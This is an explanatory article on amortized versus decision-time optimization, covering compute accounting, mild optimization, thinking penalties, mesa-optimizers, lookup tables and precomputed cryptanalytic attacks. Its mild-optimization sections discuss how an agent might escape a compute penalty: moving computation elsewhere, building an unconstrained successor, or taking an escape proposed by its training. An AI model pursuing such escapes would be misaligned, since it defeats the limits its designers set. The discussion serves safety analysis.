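# Amortized optimization: compute spent on each decision and optimization stored in trained weights

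## Optimizing at decision time and optimizing in advance

Amortized optimization means training a model in advance to predict the answers to a class of optimization problems, so that each new problem takes very little compute to solve. In direct optimization, by contrast, a system searches for a good answer to each problem when it arises.

A chess program can choose a move in either way. It can search several moves deep through its legal moves and the opponent's replies, score the final positions, and pick the move that leads to the best score it can force. This search builds a tree of possible games, which the program discards after the decision. Alternatively, the program can run the position once through a neural network trained on millions of earlier positions and play the move with the highest output. Both methods may choose the same move, but the search does nearly all of its computing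 after the position appears on the board, while nearly all of the computing behind the network's move happened during training.

A policy is a rule or network that maps a situation to an action, so both programs are policies. A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output. Training adjusts the network's weights, the stored numbers that determine its output for each input. Training compute is the computation used to produce those weights, including the computation used to make the training data where a source states it. Decision-time compute, also called test-time or inference compute, is the computation used to make one decision.

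An effort measure is a number meant to measure how much optimizing an agent did for a decision. Decision-time compute is the obvious candidate, since an observer can measure it. The searching program scores high on this measure and the network scores very low, even when they play the same move.

### The formal contrast

*Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) sets out a formulation that covers statistics, robotics and several other fields. It starts from a family of problems that share an objective J. Each problem has a context c, which the solver can't change, and an answer z, which the solver chooses. J(z; c) measures how bad the answer z is in the context c. In chess, c is the position, z is the move, and J could be the probability of losing after that move. In Amos's example of a simulated humanoid robot, the context is 45 numbers describing the angles and speeds of the body,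 and the answer is 17 joint torques.

Direct optimization solves a separate problem for each context:

argmin over z of J(z; c)

Amortized optimization takes a function f with adjustable parameters θ, usually a network and its weights, together with a probability distribution p over the contexts likely to come up. It then solves one larger problem in advance:

argmin over θ of E[ J( f(c; θ); c ) ], with c drawn from p

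The E stands for the average over contexts. Once training has settled θ, answering a new context means evaluating f once.

Both lines minimize the same J, but direct optimization adjusts the answer itself, while amortized optimization adjusts parameters shared across contexts. Amos points out that the two are identical in the limiting case where p puts all its weight on a single context and f simply outputs θ. Training f by gradient descent (repeated small steps in the direction that lowers J) is then the same as solving that one problem by gradient descent. Training is therefore optimization in the same sense that search is.

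The tutorial covers only continuous answers, such as torques. Choosing a chess move is a discrete problem, and learning methods for discrete problems differ considerably because the objective often has no usable gradient. The work is still divided between training and decision time in the same way.

### Learning from solved examples or from the objective

One of the two main ways to find θ is to learn from solved examples. A slow solver computes the best answer for many contexts, and training adjusts θ to reduce the average squared distance between the network's answers and the solver's. Amos recommends this for distilling known solutions into a faster model. Distillation means training a network to reproduce the outputs of a slower or larger process. In robotics, the same method is called behavioral cloning, and the examples are an expert's recorded actions.

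Training with this method doesn't require evaluating J, which may take a lot of computation. But the solutions used for training still have to be produced, and the method can fail where a context has several equally good answers. For example, a car can pass a tree on the left or on the right, but a network trained on a mixture of both to minimize squared distance will steer towards the tree. Squared distance also ignores J, so two errors of the same size count equally even if one is harmless and the other disastrous.

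The other way is to learn from the objective itself. The network proposes an answer, J scores it, and the gradient of J shows how to change θ so that the answer would score better. This method needs no solved examples, and it works well when a problem has several good answers, because the network can learn to give any of them. However, it usually needs gradients of J, and it can get stuck at an answer that is better than nearby answers but not the best. Many reinforcement learning systems work this way. One network learns to estimate the value of actions, and a policy network learns to pick actions with high estimated values.

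Whether a model learns from solved examples or from the objective affects how to count compute. With solved examples, a slow solver may do much of the search before training starts, and a count of training compute that leaves out generating the data will miss that search. When the model learns from the objective, the optimization happens during training.

### The gain in speed and the error that remains

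Amos measured the speed-up on a variational autoencoder, a model that turns each image into a probability distribution over short codes and reconstructs the image from one of those codes. Finding the best distribution for an image is an optimization problem. The trained network predicted the solutions for a batch of 1,024 images of handwritten digits in about 0.4 milliseconds. Adam, a widely used gradient-based optimizer, needed about 8 seconds to reach the same quality from scratch, and Amos puts the speed-up at 25,000 times. For the humanoid robot, a learned policy was about 1,000 times faster than optimizing the torques again in each state. Neither figure includes training time, and a solver built for the particular problem might well have done better than Adam.

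This speed comes with some loss of accuracy, because one function has to serve every context. Its answer to a given context is usually somewhat worse than the answer a dedicated search would find. *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (Cremer, Li and Duvenaud, 2018) named this shortfall the amortization gap. In the notation above, it is the average of J(f(c; θ); c) minus the average of the lowest J attainable in each context.

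To measure the gap, they trained autoencoders on three sets of images, then optimized the distribution separately for individual images until it stopped improving. With the simplest type of distribution, the gap was 1.34 nats (a nat is a unit of log-probability) for handwritten digits, 4.22 for pictures of clothing, and 37.47 for a simplified set of small photographs, measured on only 100 images. The distributions were also too simple to match the true ones exactly, which added a further 1.43, 3.06 and 14.75 nats of error. For clothing and photographs, the shared network was the larger source of error. A larger network cut the gap to 1.11 nats for digits and 3.09 for clothing.

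The gap appeared on images from the training set, so unfamiliarity cannot explain it. Contexts unlike those in training add a separate error. Amos notes that a system can often check how good its predicted answers are and pass the bad ones to a slower solver.

### Origin of the term

To amortize a cost is to spread it out. The word came into this field through statistics, where inference means working out which unseen causes probably produced some data. In *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, Gershman and Goodman (2014) observed that nearly all general-purpose inference algorithms are memoryless, so they repeat the whole calculation when given the same question again. An amortized algorithm reuses earlier work. Gershman and Goodman credited Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2013) with a method for doing this, and looked for signs of reuse in people.

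Their 146 participants judged whether officers in a military hierarchy had defected, given what was known about other officers. When a simple question came before a harder one that contained it, a participant's answer to the simple question helped to predict their answer to the harder one (a correlation of 0.28). There was no significant correlation when the simple question came afterwards. In a second experiment, people also answered the harder question faster if the simple one came first. The first effect is modest but consistent with reuse. Gershman and Goodman also noted that storing a more complex inference saves more computing time but takes more memory.

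The variational autoencoder made amortized inference prominent in machine learning from 2013 onwards. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) describes amortized inference as the dominant approach since then, but says its estimates are generally worse than those of methods that work on each case separately.

Reinforcement learning had long done much the same thing under other names, since a policy network predicts which action is best in the current state. Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) made the connection explicit in *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference*. They sorted the field's algorithms by whether they optimize afresh for each state or learn a function across states. They found that planning algorithms generally do the former, while methods that learn a policy without a model of the environment generally do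 the latter.

Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, then brought the distinction into AI safety under the names "direct" and "amortized", and argued that the two types of optimizer probably differ in safety. His account of amortized optimization is a little narrower than Amos's because it centers on learning from a dataset of inputs and successful solutions. In his account, a direct optimizer with unlimited compute would find the best answer to the problem. An amortized optimizer with unlimited compute would reach the best estimate of the answer that its data support, which may be worse if the data contain nothing as good as the best answer.

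### Why most systems are hybrids

Few systems that search rely on search alone. According to Millidge, a planner typically starts from the actions that a trained network proposes and uses a learned estimate of a position's value instead of searching everything that could follow from it, as the Go program AlphaGo does. This is mainly to save compute. A tree of possibilities grows exponentially with depth, so an unguided search uses most of its compute on poor moves. A network alone needs little compute but leaves the amortization gap. A short search that starts from the network's answer can remove part of that error with much less compute than a full search.

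Amos calls a model fully amortized if it never uses J after training, and semi-amortized if it does, typically over several steps. Marino, Piché and colleagues (2020), in *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization*, built a semi-amortized policy for simulated robots. It revised its choice five times at each time step, using the gradient of the estimated value each time, and performed better on benchmark tasks than a standard policy network, which outputs its choice in one pass.

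Extra computation at decision time is less useful when the objective is inaccurate. Here, the value estimates contained errors, and the revising policy exploited them more than the one-pass policy did, which made the estimates too optimistic. Marino and colleagues reduced the problem by penalizing uncertain estimates more heavily.

Hybrids can also search more for some decisions than for others. Millidge and colleagues suggested running compute-intensive planning only where it is absolutely necessary and relying on the learned function elsewhere. Decision-time compute would then vary, but every decision would draw on the same training.

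### When training pays for itself

Let T be the cost of training, s the cost of searching for an answer to one case, and a the cost of one answer from the trained network, all in the same unit. After n cases, search has cost s × n in total, and the amortized system has cost T + a × n. The totals are equal at

n = T / (s − a)

and beyond that number of cases training is cheaper. The formula assumes that s is larger than a; otherwise training never pays.

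Suppose training a network takes as much compute as 1 billion forward passes, a search takes 1,600 passes per decision, and the trained network alone takes 1. Using the network instead of searching saves 1,599 passes per decision, so it makes up for the training compute after 1,000,000,000 / 1,599, or about 625,000, decisions. If the training compute is divided equally among decisions, the amortized system uses 10,001 passes per decision over the first 100,000 decisions, far more than search. The average falls to 101 over 10 million decisions and to 2 over a billion.

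The calculation is fair only if both systems answer equally well. *Meta Optimal Transport* (Amos, Luise and colleagues, 2023) meets that condition on problems of finding the most efficient way to move one distribution of mass onto another. A network predicts a solution in about 0.00005 seconds, and a standard solver then refines it to a fixed accuracy. Starting from the prediction cut the average solving time from 4.5 to 2.3 milliseconds for images of digits, and from 0.88 to 0.078 seconds for problems on a sphere. The experiments took a few hours on a single graphics processor. If we assume that training took one hour, it would make up for that time after about 4,500 problems on the sphere, but only after about 1.6 million problems with digits. Amos warns that training the model often takes more computation than solving the original problems would have.

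As the number of decisions grows, the average compute per decision, including training, falls towards a, the compute needed for a single forward pass. Counting only the compute used while the system is choosing gives that low figure from the start. In the worked example, this count is 1 for the trained network and 1,600 for the search at every decision. After break-even, each decision appears to take little compute even when training is included. If the network's choices are as good as the search's, did the agent that ran it exert little effort?

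## A proposal to make agents milder by charging them for thinking

Mild optimization means pursuing a goal well enough without pushing towards extreme solutions. One proposal for achieving it penalizes the agent for the computation it uses. If the penalty covers only decision-time compute, a trained network receives almost no penalty.

### Why a modest goal does not make a mild agent

Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates the idea with an AI told to paint one car pink. If the AI optimizes mildly, it paints one car and stops, whereas if it optimizes as hard as it can, it might fill the galaxies with pink cars.

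An agent that maximizes expected utility would go to the same lengths even if its goal were limited. Suppose the AI's utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so a second pink car adds nothing. The AI can never be completely certain that it has succeeded, so it ranks a plan with a 0.9999 probability of producing a pink car above one with a probability of 0.999. Turning all reachable matter into pink cars might raise the probability slightly further.

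A satisficing rule accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a threshold, such as 0.95. Painting one car and stopping meets the threshold, but so does a plan with a 0.99999999 probability of success, whatever else that plan does to the world. The rule therefore permits mild plans but gives the agent no reason to prefer them. A satisficing agent could also build a maximizer and give it the job, since that would probably meet the threshold. Arbital describes quantilizers, which choose at random from a top fraction of outcomes, as more promising.

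Mildness also differs from low impact. An agent told to keep its side effects small might put all its effort into driving them to zero, and if the measure of impact has a subtle flaw, the agent could exploit it. An agent that optimizes mildly searches less hard for ways to reduce measured impact, so it is less likely to find the flaw.

### Making search earn its cost

Kinniment (2022), in *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, starts from the fact that an agent's thinking takes place in the same world that the agent acts on, for example as a process running on a chip. An agent of this kind is "embedded", and its utility function can refer to its own thinking just as it can refer to cars. Kinniment proposes a thinking penalty, a cost in the agent's objective for the computation it uses in deciding. In a simple version, the agent maximizes

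U(s, C) = U_task(s) − U_compute(C)

Here s is the strategy the agent carries out, U_task(s) is how well that strategy does the task, C is the compute used to search for it, and U_compute(C) is the penalty for that compute. The agent still maximizes expected utility, but it gains from further search only while the expected increase in U_task exceeds the added compute penalty.

Because the agent remains a maximizer, it needs no special decision rule that it might later replace. Kinniment suggests this could make its mildness more stable than a satisficer's, at least in the simple model. The penalty might even lead an agent to shut itself down. An agent solving a set of puzzles would reach a point where the penalty for checking its answers again exceeds the gain, and from then on it does best by using as little compute as possible. If the puzzles are too hard or the penalty is too high, it reaches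 that point before solving anything.

### The slot machine

Kinniment illustrates the effect with a slot machine that prints tickets. Each ticket costs c and shows a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The player can buy any number of tickets, then cashes in the highest one for a payoff equal to its number. A ticket represents a candidate strategy, its number represents the strategy's task utility, and c represents the compute needed to find and evaluate the strategy.

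Suppose the best ticket so far is worth u. A new ticket beats it with probability 1 − u, and when it does, the average improvement is half the remaining distance, (1 − u)/2. The expected gain from one more ticket is the product:

(1 − u)² / 2

The player should stop once c is larger than this gain, which happens when

u > 1 − √(2c)

Looking one ticket ahead is enough to decide whether to stop. The best ticket so far never gets worse, so the expected gain from another ticket never grows. If one more ticket isn't worth its cost, a longer series of tickets isn't either.

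If each ticket costs 0.02, the threshold is 1 − √0.04 = 0.8. Each ticket has a 0.2 probability of beating that, so the player buys 5 tickets on average. The accepted ticket's value is uniformly distributed between 0.8 and 1, so it averages 0.9. If tickets were free, the player would never accept a value below 1, and if they cost more than 0.5, even the first wouldn't be worth buying. The player always maximizes total payoff, but charging for tickets makes the best policy look like satisficing, and a higher charge for thinking lowers the threshold.

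Unlike the player, who knows the distribution of tickets and the cost of each, an agent making real decisions usually has to estimate what it would gain from more thinking, and making that estimate also takes compute. Kinniment expects higher costs to reduce deliberation in general, but says the effect on an agent's behavior may be less simple and less safe than satisficing.

### Loopholes in the penalty

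Kinniment doubts that anyone could write a thinking penalty without loopholes, mainly because an agent could delegate its thinking by moving computation to another machine or building a successor. It seems very hard to write a penalty that penalizes the agent for this delegated thinking without also penalizing it for all the thinking that people will ever do.

The post's most distinctive suggestion is that even a poor penalty could make the agent less likely to evade it. Suppose the agent has an "escape" action that moves its computation somewhere the penalty doesn't reach. This action would score extremely well, and an unlimited search would find it. But on the first step the penalty still applies to the agent's thinking, so it takes the first action it finds that is good enough. If many ordinary actions are good enough, the agent will probably find one of them before it finds the escape.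 One commenter objected that the agent would build a copy of itself without the constraint. Kinniment replied that the suggestion addresses this kind of gaming by making the agent less likely to find or choose such an action.

The protection ends if the agent fully escapes the penalty, because it then goes back to maximizing. If the chance of escape were 1% at every step, the chance of at least one escape within 100 steps would be about 63%, and it would approach certainty over a longer run. A partial escape also reduces the penalty on further search, making further escapes more likely, so Kinniment warns of sudden changes from mild to extreme behavior.

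Deliberation is also hard to separate from execution. In the formula, C covers only the search for a strategy, but a workable penalty would probably apply to all the compute an agent uses. It would then also favor strategies that take little compute to carry out, so designers could not adjust the mildness of the search without changing which strategies look attractive. Kinniment suggests tasks where execution takes little compute, or about the same amount for every strategy, but expects a bias towards simple strategies even then.

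Kinniment describes the arguments as rough and exploratory, and doesn't expect a straightforward version of the proposal to make real agents stably mild. The post lists questions for further work, including how to count the compute used during training.

### The same slot machine after training

The following extension of the slot machine is not Kinniment's. Suppose the designers first train a network to propose strategies, and its proposals are spread evenly between 0.9 and 1 instead of between 0 and 1. The agent still pays 0.02 for each ticket. When tickets come from the top part of the scale, with width w, the expected gain from one more is (1 − u)² / (2w), and the threshold becomes

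1 − √(2cw)

With w = 0.1, the threshold is 1 − √0.004, or about 0.937. Each ticket now has about a 0.63 probability of exceeding it, so on average the agent draws about 1.6 tickets and accepts one worth about 0.968.

| Range of tickets | Cost per ticket | Threshold | Average draws | Average accepted ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.9 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.002 | 0.937 | 15.8 | 0.968 |
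| 0.9 to 1 | 0.02 | 0.937 | 1.6 | 0.968 |

Training cuts the agent's recorded thinking by about two thirds and makes the result more extreme. An untrained agent would reach the same result only if the charge for thinking were a tenth as large, and it would need about ten times as many draws as the trained agent. If the designers collected 1,000 training examples above 0.9 by buying tickets at random, they bought about 10,000 tickets, and the agent pays for none of them.

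Raising the penalty doesn't restore the earlier result. At a penalty of 0.05 per ticket, the trained agent accepts whatever it draws first, which is worth 0.95 on average. A higher penalty can't lower that average. It only reduces the agent's net payoff, until at 0.95 the agent has no reason to draw at all.

The example depends on the network having been trained to propose high-scoring strategies. Such strategies are dangerous only if the task utility is a flawed description of what people want, because those with the highest scores are then more likely to exploit the flaws. A network trained to imitate ordinary human solutions might propose ordinary ones, and using it could make the agent milder.

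Training can also weaken the protection against loopholes, which depends on the agent finding ordinary good-enough actions before it finds the escape. If escapes make up 1% of the good-enough actions and the agent considers those actions in random order, it takes an escape 1% of the time. But if escaping earned high scores during training, the network may propose an escape first, and an agent charged for thinking will then stop searching.

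### Time penalties and precomputation

In the example, the designers happened to have a trained network. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that a time penalty might itself push the training process to produce such a network. They call the training process the base optimizer. A trained network that runs a search is a mesa-optimizer, and the goal of that search is its mesa-objective, which may differ from the goal the network was trained on.

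The proposal rests on the hypothesis that consistently good performance takes some minimum amount of optimization, measured in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidates. Either the training process or the trained network can do this optimization, and the proposal includes a simple formula for how it would be divided between them. In the slot-machine example, the untrained agent keeps the top fifth of tickets, which takes about 2.3 bits, all at decision time. With the trained proposer, training supplies about 3.3 bits and the agent adds only 0.7.

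A time penalty on the trained network discourages optimization at decision time but not during training. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect the training process to do more of the optimization, by precomputing heuristics that the network can apply quickly. They see this as a benefit because a network of heuristics runs no search of its own, so it has no mesa-objective to pursue in situations its designers never considered.

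Hubinger and colleagues call the time penalty "a double-edged sword" because it could also make any search that does survive more dangerous. Working out how each action affects the true goal takes time. A network can save that time if training gives it a proxy, a simpler goal that usually goes along with the true one. They compare this to evolution, which selected for reproduction but gave people goals such as finding food and avoiding pain. A child without those goals would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces its chances of having children twenty years later. A proxy works well while it stays connected to the true goal, but it can fail badly when conditions change. A time penalty might favor a network with a proxy goal even where a network with the right goal would perform better on the task.

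Both effects are theoretical predictions, and Hubinger and colleagues deliberately offer no experiments. Their argument concerns a penalty on time in the training process, while Kinniment's penalty is part of the agent's utility function. In practice there may be little difference, because developers can't write a utility function directly into a network's weights and would probably have to create the penalty by rewarding low compute during training. Kinniment cites Hubinger and colleagues' discussion in a footnote but leaves open how the two penalties interact.

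### Networks trained with a charge for computation

Kinniment gives adaptive computation time as a straightforward example of a compute penalty. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, introduced this method for networks that apply the same layers repeatedly. An extra output, the halting unit, determines how many steps the network takes on each input. Training then minimizes

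prediction error + τ × ponder cost

The ponder cost is approximately the number of steps, and τ sets the penalty per step. Without this penalty, a network would tend to use as many steps as it could.

In one test, networks had to decide whether a list of 64 numbers contained an odd number of ones. A network limited to one step was wrong almost 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With an adaptive number of steps and a τ of 0.03 or less, the average error was below 5%. The results depended heavily on τ, and Graves found no obvious way to choose it. He speculated that a higher τ led networks to process larger chunks of the list in each step. If so, penalizing steps made the networks do more work in each one, which is similar to the precomputation that Hubinger and colleagues predict.

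Graves also found a loophole in an alternative penalty, which was based on the expected number of steps. The networks learned to give the first step almost all of the halting probability, which kept the penalty low even though they went on computing for many more steps. The output was an average weighted by those probabilities, and the networks made the values in the last step so large that they dominated the average despite their small weight.

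Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, questioned whether minimizing steps is a good objective. Their method penalizes a network when its pattern of halting departs from a preset distribution, which also encourages it to try different numbers of steps. On the parity task, networks given a preset average of 10 steps settled at about 3, and networks failed only when the preset average was about 1. After training on lists with up to 48 nonzero entries, PonderNet increased to about 5 steps on lists with 49 to 96 and was almost always right, while adaptive computation time did no better than chance.

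In language models, the penalty for thinking is now usually based on the length of the written reasoning, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). In the basic version that *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes, the reward for a correct answer is 1 minus a small amount for each token, and a wrong answer gets no reward. This basic penalty often makes models less accurate, partly because it doesn't adjust for the difficulty of the problem. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a remedy that estimates difficulty from the model's success rate over several attempts and penalizes length more on easy problems. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) varies the penalty according to the role of each part of the reasoning.

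In other recent methods, the model controls whether or how long it thinks. In *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026), the model first produces a control token that selects either written reasoning or an immediate answer. *Learning to Ponder* (2025) is closer to Graves's method because its model refines its internal state until its confidence is high enough or its compute budget runs out.

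A penalty can also apply to visible signs of thinking. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reducing the reward for correct answers that contained words such as "wait" and "hmm", in a version of the language model meant to answer without extended reasoning. Near the end of training, the average mathematics answer contained 0.6 such words with the penalty and 7.3 in a run without it. The rate per thousand characters fell proportionally less, from 0.75 to 0.21, so the answers evidently became shorter too.

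All these charges apply during training, while the weights can still change. A model can write less because it has dropped useless text, or because its weights now do computation that it used to write out. The token count falls in both cases, so we can't use it to measure how much of the optimization has moved into the weights.

### Delegated optimization

Penalizing an agent for its own computation doesn't satisfy one of Arbital's conditions for mildness. The agent might find that the easiest way to do a job is to build a second AI that optimizes hard. Arbital holds that this shouldn't count as mild, even if building the second AI took the first very little effort, though building another equally mild agent could be acceptable. The condition also covers optimizers that arise as a side effect, inside the agent or in its environment, when the agent knowingly allows them because that is easier.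 Their optimizing power should count towards the agent's total.

Training resembles delegation in that a training process optimizes hard and the agent then uses the result with little effort of its own. But Arbital's examples are all things that the agent brings about, whereas training normally takes place before the agent exists. A penalty works by changing what an agent chooses to do, so a penalty at decision time cannot change training that is already finished. On this view, the designers are responsible for the training.

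However, an agent with a thinking penalty could itself train a network to plan its work, then run that network using almost no compute. This is delegation in Arbital's sense, and the training should count. If the designers had instead trained an identical network and installed it in advance, the agent would make the same decisions and put the same pressure on any flaw in its objective. A measure that counts only the training an agent starts would give these two agents very different scores for the same behavior.

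## Tables computed in advance for chess endgames and code-breaking

A lookup table stores answers computed in advance, so a program only has to find the right entry, whereas a trained network still has to compute its answer to each new case. Chess programs have complete tables for positions with few pieces. Code-breakers use smaller tables and do the rest of the search during the attack. Cryptographers have argued in detail about whether the computation counted for an attack should include preparing the table.

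### Solving chess endgames backwards

An endgame table covers every legal position with a given set of pieces, such as king and rook against king. For each position it records whether the side to move wins, loses or draws if both sides play perfectly. A search during a game starts from one position and works forwards. The programs that build endgame tables work backwards from finished games, a method known as retrograde analysis:

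1. List every legal arrangement of the pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move.
2. Mark every checkmate as a loss for the side to move.
3. Take back one move from each lost position. The positions this leads to are wins, because the player to move can play into the opponent's loss.
4. Find the positions where every legal move leads to a win for the opponent, and mark them as losses.
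5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until nothing new turns up. The positions still unmarked are draws, because neither side can force a win.
6. Store the results, usually with the number of moves still needed.

Captures and pawn promotions change the set of pieces, so the program has to finish the tables for those other sets first.

revoof, in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, announced on the chess site Lichess that Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man had completed the first free set of tables for seven pieces, counting the kings. It covers 423,836,835,667,331 positions. The computation took five months on two machines, one of which had 384 processor threads and more than a terabyte of memory. That is an average of about 32 million positions per second. Compression reduces the tables to 18.4 terabytes, or about 0.35 bits per position. An earlier seven-piece set from 2012 took up around 140 terabytes,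 according to ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview*.

With the tables on disk, a single lookup gives the true result of a position. To choose a move, a program looks up the position after each legal move and picks one that keeps the best result. In one seven-piece position, White needs 1,034 half-moves (turns by either player) to force a winning capture, and a program without the tables would have to search that far ahead to find it. Black could claim a draw long before then, because the rules allow it after fifty moves by each side without a capture or pawn move. The new tables therefore record the distance to the next capture, pawn move or mate, which lets a program play perfectly under that rule too.

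The table holds a separate exact answer for every context c it covers, so its amortization gap is zero there, but it has no entries for positions with eight pieces. Chess engines therefore combine the table with search. From a position with more pieces than the table covers, they search ahead, look up the endgames they reach, and use the results to decide which endgames to aim for.

### A table that could hold a conversation

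In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a table like those for endgames, but for conversation. His machine takes an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. People can type only a finite number of conversations in an hour, so a very large team of programmers could in principle list all those in which the machine's replies make sense. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write what one particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would say.

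When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence. It answers each later message the same way, using only conversations that match everything said so far. It can reply sensibly to anything, yet Block held that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence it shows belongs to the programmers. He concluded that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. He compared the machine to a two-way radio, which also passes on someone else's intelligence. Unlike a person answering by radio, who hears the question first, the programmers finish their work before the conversation starts.

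One objection is that this reasoning would credit every machine's intelligence to its makers. Block replied that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own, but a programmer thought of every pun in his table. A trained network doesn't fit either description neatly, since nobody wrote its answers but much of the work of finding them happened during training.

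*GAZP vs. GLUT* (Yudkowsky, 2008) discussed a similar giant lookup table (GLUT) that reproduces everything a human brain would do, including talk about being conscious. Yudkowsky asked where the table came from. Almost none of the possible tables match a human being, so something must have singled this one out. The obvious explanation is that someone ran a computational model of a brain on every possible input and recorded the outputs. The table's talk about consciousness would then come from the conscious process that produced its entries, just as the words heard over a phone come from the person on the line. If someone instead picked the table out of a huge collection of random ones, the explanation lies in whatever did the picking. Yudkowsky accepted that a table drawn by pure chance would not be conscious.

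In both arguments, the performance comes from what happened before the first lookup, although neither argument is about compute. An observer who measured only the lookups would miss everything that happened before them.

One objection is that such a table would be too large to exist. Block considered a rough estimate of 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words. An hour's conversation might contain 100 of them, which gives 10^1500 possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Yudkowsky calculated that even 20 remarks of ten words each, drawn from a vocabulary of 850 words, would need 7.6 × 10^585 entries. By comparison, the seven-piece chess tables cover about 4 × 10^14 positions.

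Block answered that his argument needs only a logically possible machine, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence based on behavior alone. Defenders of the definition could add that an intelligent system must avoid this explosive growth. But that would concede his point, since the added requirement is about how the system works inside.

The reply protects the philosophical argument, but size still limits what real systems can store. *GAZP vs. GLUT* gives the ordinary programmer's view that a table makes sense when a program will use a function often and the function has few possible inputs, or when computing time is plentiful beforehand and scarce later. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, a post about the theory of agents, adds that a table with enough entries always takes a longer program than one that computes the function, because even the most efficient encoding of the entries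 grows with their number. A system of limited size that handles a very wide range of cases must therefore store something more compact than answers, such as rules or weights, and compute each answer from it.

### Trading preparation for time and memory

Code-breaking allows a compromise between searching for each answer and storing every answer in advance. A cipher scrambles a message using a secret key, and an attacker can try all N possible keys, which takes up to N operations and almost no memory. Alternatively, the attacker can encrypt one standard message under every key in advance and store the results in a table. Finding a key then takes about one operation, but the table needs N entries.

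Hellman (1980), in *A Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off*, described a method between exhaustive search and a full lookup table. For a cipher with N possible keys, the method recovers each key with about N^(2/3) operations and N^(2/3) words of memory, after about N operations of preparation.

The attacker needs the encrypted form, under the unknown key, of some fixed message, such as eight blank spaces. Let f(K) be that message encrypted with key K and trimmed to the length of a key. Computing f is easy, but working back from f(K) to K amounts to breaking the cipher. Because the output of f has the form of a key, the attacker can apply f to it again.

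In the preparation phase, the attacker picks m random keys and applies f to each of them t times in a row. This produces m chains of keys, but the attacker stores only the first and last key of each chain. Later, the attacker learns f(K) for the key K in use from an intercepted message. The attacker applies f to that value repeatedly, checking after each step whether the result is one of the stored endpoints. If it is, K probably lies on the chain with that endpoint, so the attacker rebuilds the chain from its first key to find K. The attacker then tests the key, because two chains can merge and the match is sometimes a false alarm.

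Each table covers up to m × t keys while storing only m chains. Merging limits how far this can go, and beyond the point where m × t² = N, more or longer chains add little. Hellman set m and t both equal to N^(1/3). One table then covers about N^(2/3) of the N keys, so the attacker needs about N^(1/3) tables, each with a different way of trimming the output. Leaving out constant factors, the totals are:

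- memory: N^(1/3) tables × N^(1/3) chains = N^(2/3)
- time per attack: N^(1/3) tables × N^(1/3) steps = N^(2/3)
- preparation: N^(1/3) tables × N^(2/3) steps = N

In a small test with 1,024 possible keys, 20 tables covered 81.3% of them, close to the predicted 80.7%.

Hellman also estimated the cost of attacking the Data Encryption Standard, which had about 7 × 10^16 possible keys. A machine costing about $4 million would need 1.1 years of preparation and could then find 100 keys a day. Each key would cost roughly $10, compared with $5,000 for an exhaustive search. His figure of N^(2/3) excludes the preparation because the attacker can do it "at the cryptanalyst's leisure", though he added that in practice it must not be excessive.

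The method saves no computation if it is used to find only one key, because the preparation takes as much work as an exhaustive search. Over five years, however, the machine could find about 180,000 keys. Divided equally among them, the preparation would add about 4 × 10^11 operations per key to the roughly 10^12 needed for the attack itself, an increase of about 40%. Hellman pointed out that this depends on a steady supply of keys to break.

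### One week of computing for millions of connections

In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015), Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues used preparation of this kind against real internet traffic. They attacked Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets two computers agree on a secret over a line that others can listen to. The computers openly share a large prime p and a number g. One picks a secret number a and sends the remainder when g^a is divided by p. The other does the same with a secret number b. Each then combines its own secret with the number it received to get the same shared value. An eavesdropper who could work out a from the transmitted number could compute that value too. Recovering the exponent is called the discrete logarithm problem.

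The number field sieve, the best method known at the time, has four stages. In the first three, the attacker chooses a suitable polynomial, collects many relations between numbers with only small prime factors, and solves the resulting system of equations to get a database of logarithms. In the last stage, called the descent, the attacker uses the database to find the logarithm of the intercepted number. The first three stages depend only on the prime p, so the attacker can reuse the database against everyone who shares that prime.

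For a 512-bit prime, the preparation took seven days and about 89,000 core-hours (an hour of work by one processor core), and produced a 2.5-gigabyte database. After that, a machine with 36 cores computed each logarithm in a median of 70 seconds. Adrian and colleagues collected more relations than they needed because a larger database makes the descent faster.

Of the million most popular web domains, 8.4% still accepted 512-bit keys, a leftover from American export rules of the 1990s. Of those, 82% used the same prime, which was built into many versions of the Apache web server. A flaw in the protocol let an attacker between browser and server switch the connection to these weak keys, even though modern browsers did not request them. With this attack, called Logjam, the researchers could compromise connections to more than 7% of the top million sites. In response, browser makers began rejecting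 short keys.

In an earlier attack called FREAK, less of the computation could be reused. The attacker had to factor a server's temporary key, which took several hours, and the result was useful only until the server generated a new key.

Adrian and colleagues also estimated the cost for longer primes:

| Length of prime | Preparation | Each logarithm afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | about 10 core-years | about 10 core-minutes |
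| 768 bits (estimate) | 36,500 core-years | 2 core-days |
| 1,024 bits (estimate) | 45 million core-years | 30 core-days |

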